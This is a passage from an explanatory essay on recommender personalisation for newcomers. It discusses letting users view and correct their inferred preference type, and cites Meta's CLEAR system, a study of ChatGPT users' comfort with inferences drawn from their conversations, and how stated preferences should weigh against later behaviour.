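Grouping improved predictions overall and for typical members of each group, but made them worse for atypical members. The score for detecting dissatisfied majority users fell from 0.21 to 0.08, and the score for detecting satisfied minority users fell from 0.53 to 0.46. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the method still predicted poorly for some small subgroups within the minority. Because they defined the minority by its low ratings, identifying a user's group already reveals much about whether that user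 will be satisfied. The gain might be smaller for a minority that differed in taste but was no harder to please.

### Letting people see and correct their type

A system could show each newcomer the type it has assigned and let them change it, instead of asking everyone. In the route example, this would require about 20 corrections per 100 newcomers instead of 100 answers. But all the work would fall on people outside the majority, and those who missed the setting would keep the wrong type. A correction also keeps a misplaced newcomer out of type A's count. Leaving her in would make the same mistake more likely for the next person.

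*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Meta uses on Instagram and Facebook. A language model infers a user's interests from recent activity, and the system shows some of them in plain words. The user can add or remove interests. In 7,261 ratings, 393 users judged the displayed interest accurate about 88.5% of the time.

CLEAR looks for events in the user's history that support the interests it infers, but it doesn't require this support for interests the user adds, so a newcomer can state an unusual taste before she has any history. Stating it helps her only if the system acts on it. For new interests, Meta retrieves extra candidate videos, raises their ranking and reserves some of the top positions. In a randomised experiment that removed these steps one after another, each removal reduced the share of new interests that led to a matching video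 on the same day by 8.7 to 13.7 percentage points.

Users can correct the type they are assigned only if they can understand it. Park and colleagues assume that the system asks about individual features, because groups may have no clear names and people may not know their own type. For example, a traveller who has never visited a city can't tell which kind of visitor she will be. A reward type defined by 32 learned weights would need a reliable description before anyone could accept or reject it. A list of known types would also need a "none of these" option for newcomers who don't fit.

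Showing people what a system has inferred about them can make them uncomfortable. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences from their own conversations. Participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate and were generally interested in them, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. About 10% of the inferences were both inaccurate and uncomfortable, and another 7% were accurate but uncomfortable. One participant complained that the system had turned a single request into a habit. A system might misread a newcomer's first trip in the same way. The researchers deliberately included sensitive inferences, so discomfort may be less common in ordinary use.

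Participants wanted to correct wrong inferences, but they often wanted to restrict who could use accurate ones. They were much less comfortable with advertisers using the inferences than with the company that runs the chatbot using them. A driver might likewise accept her car inferring that she avoids motorways but object to her insurer having that information.

The system also needs a rule for when later behaviour conflicts with a correction. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, gives the example of someone who reads about an illness for two weeks because a friend is having tests. The friend turns out to be well, but the reader's feed may keep showing articles about it. Trattner argues that what people ask for now should count alongside what they did before. CLEAR gives a user's explicit choices priority over later inferences until the user changes those choices.

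If the system treated a correction as ordinary evidence, a few trips could undo it. Suppose a driver says she prefers scenic roads, and the system gives her statement the same weight as a "yes" to the scenic-road question, which is 2.9 nats in favour of type B. Two trips on the fast route would cancel it, even if she took them only because she was late for work. If her statement always overrode her trips, however, the system would keep recommending scenic roads after her tastes had changed. It could keep following her statement but ask her again once many trips conflict with it.
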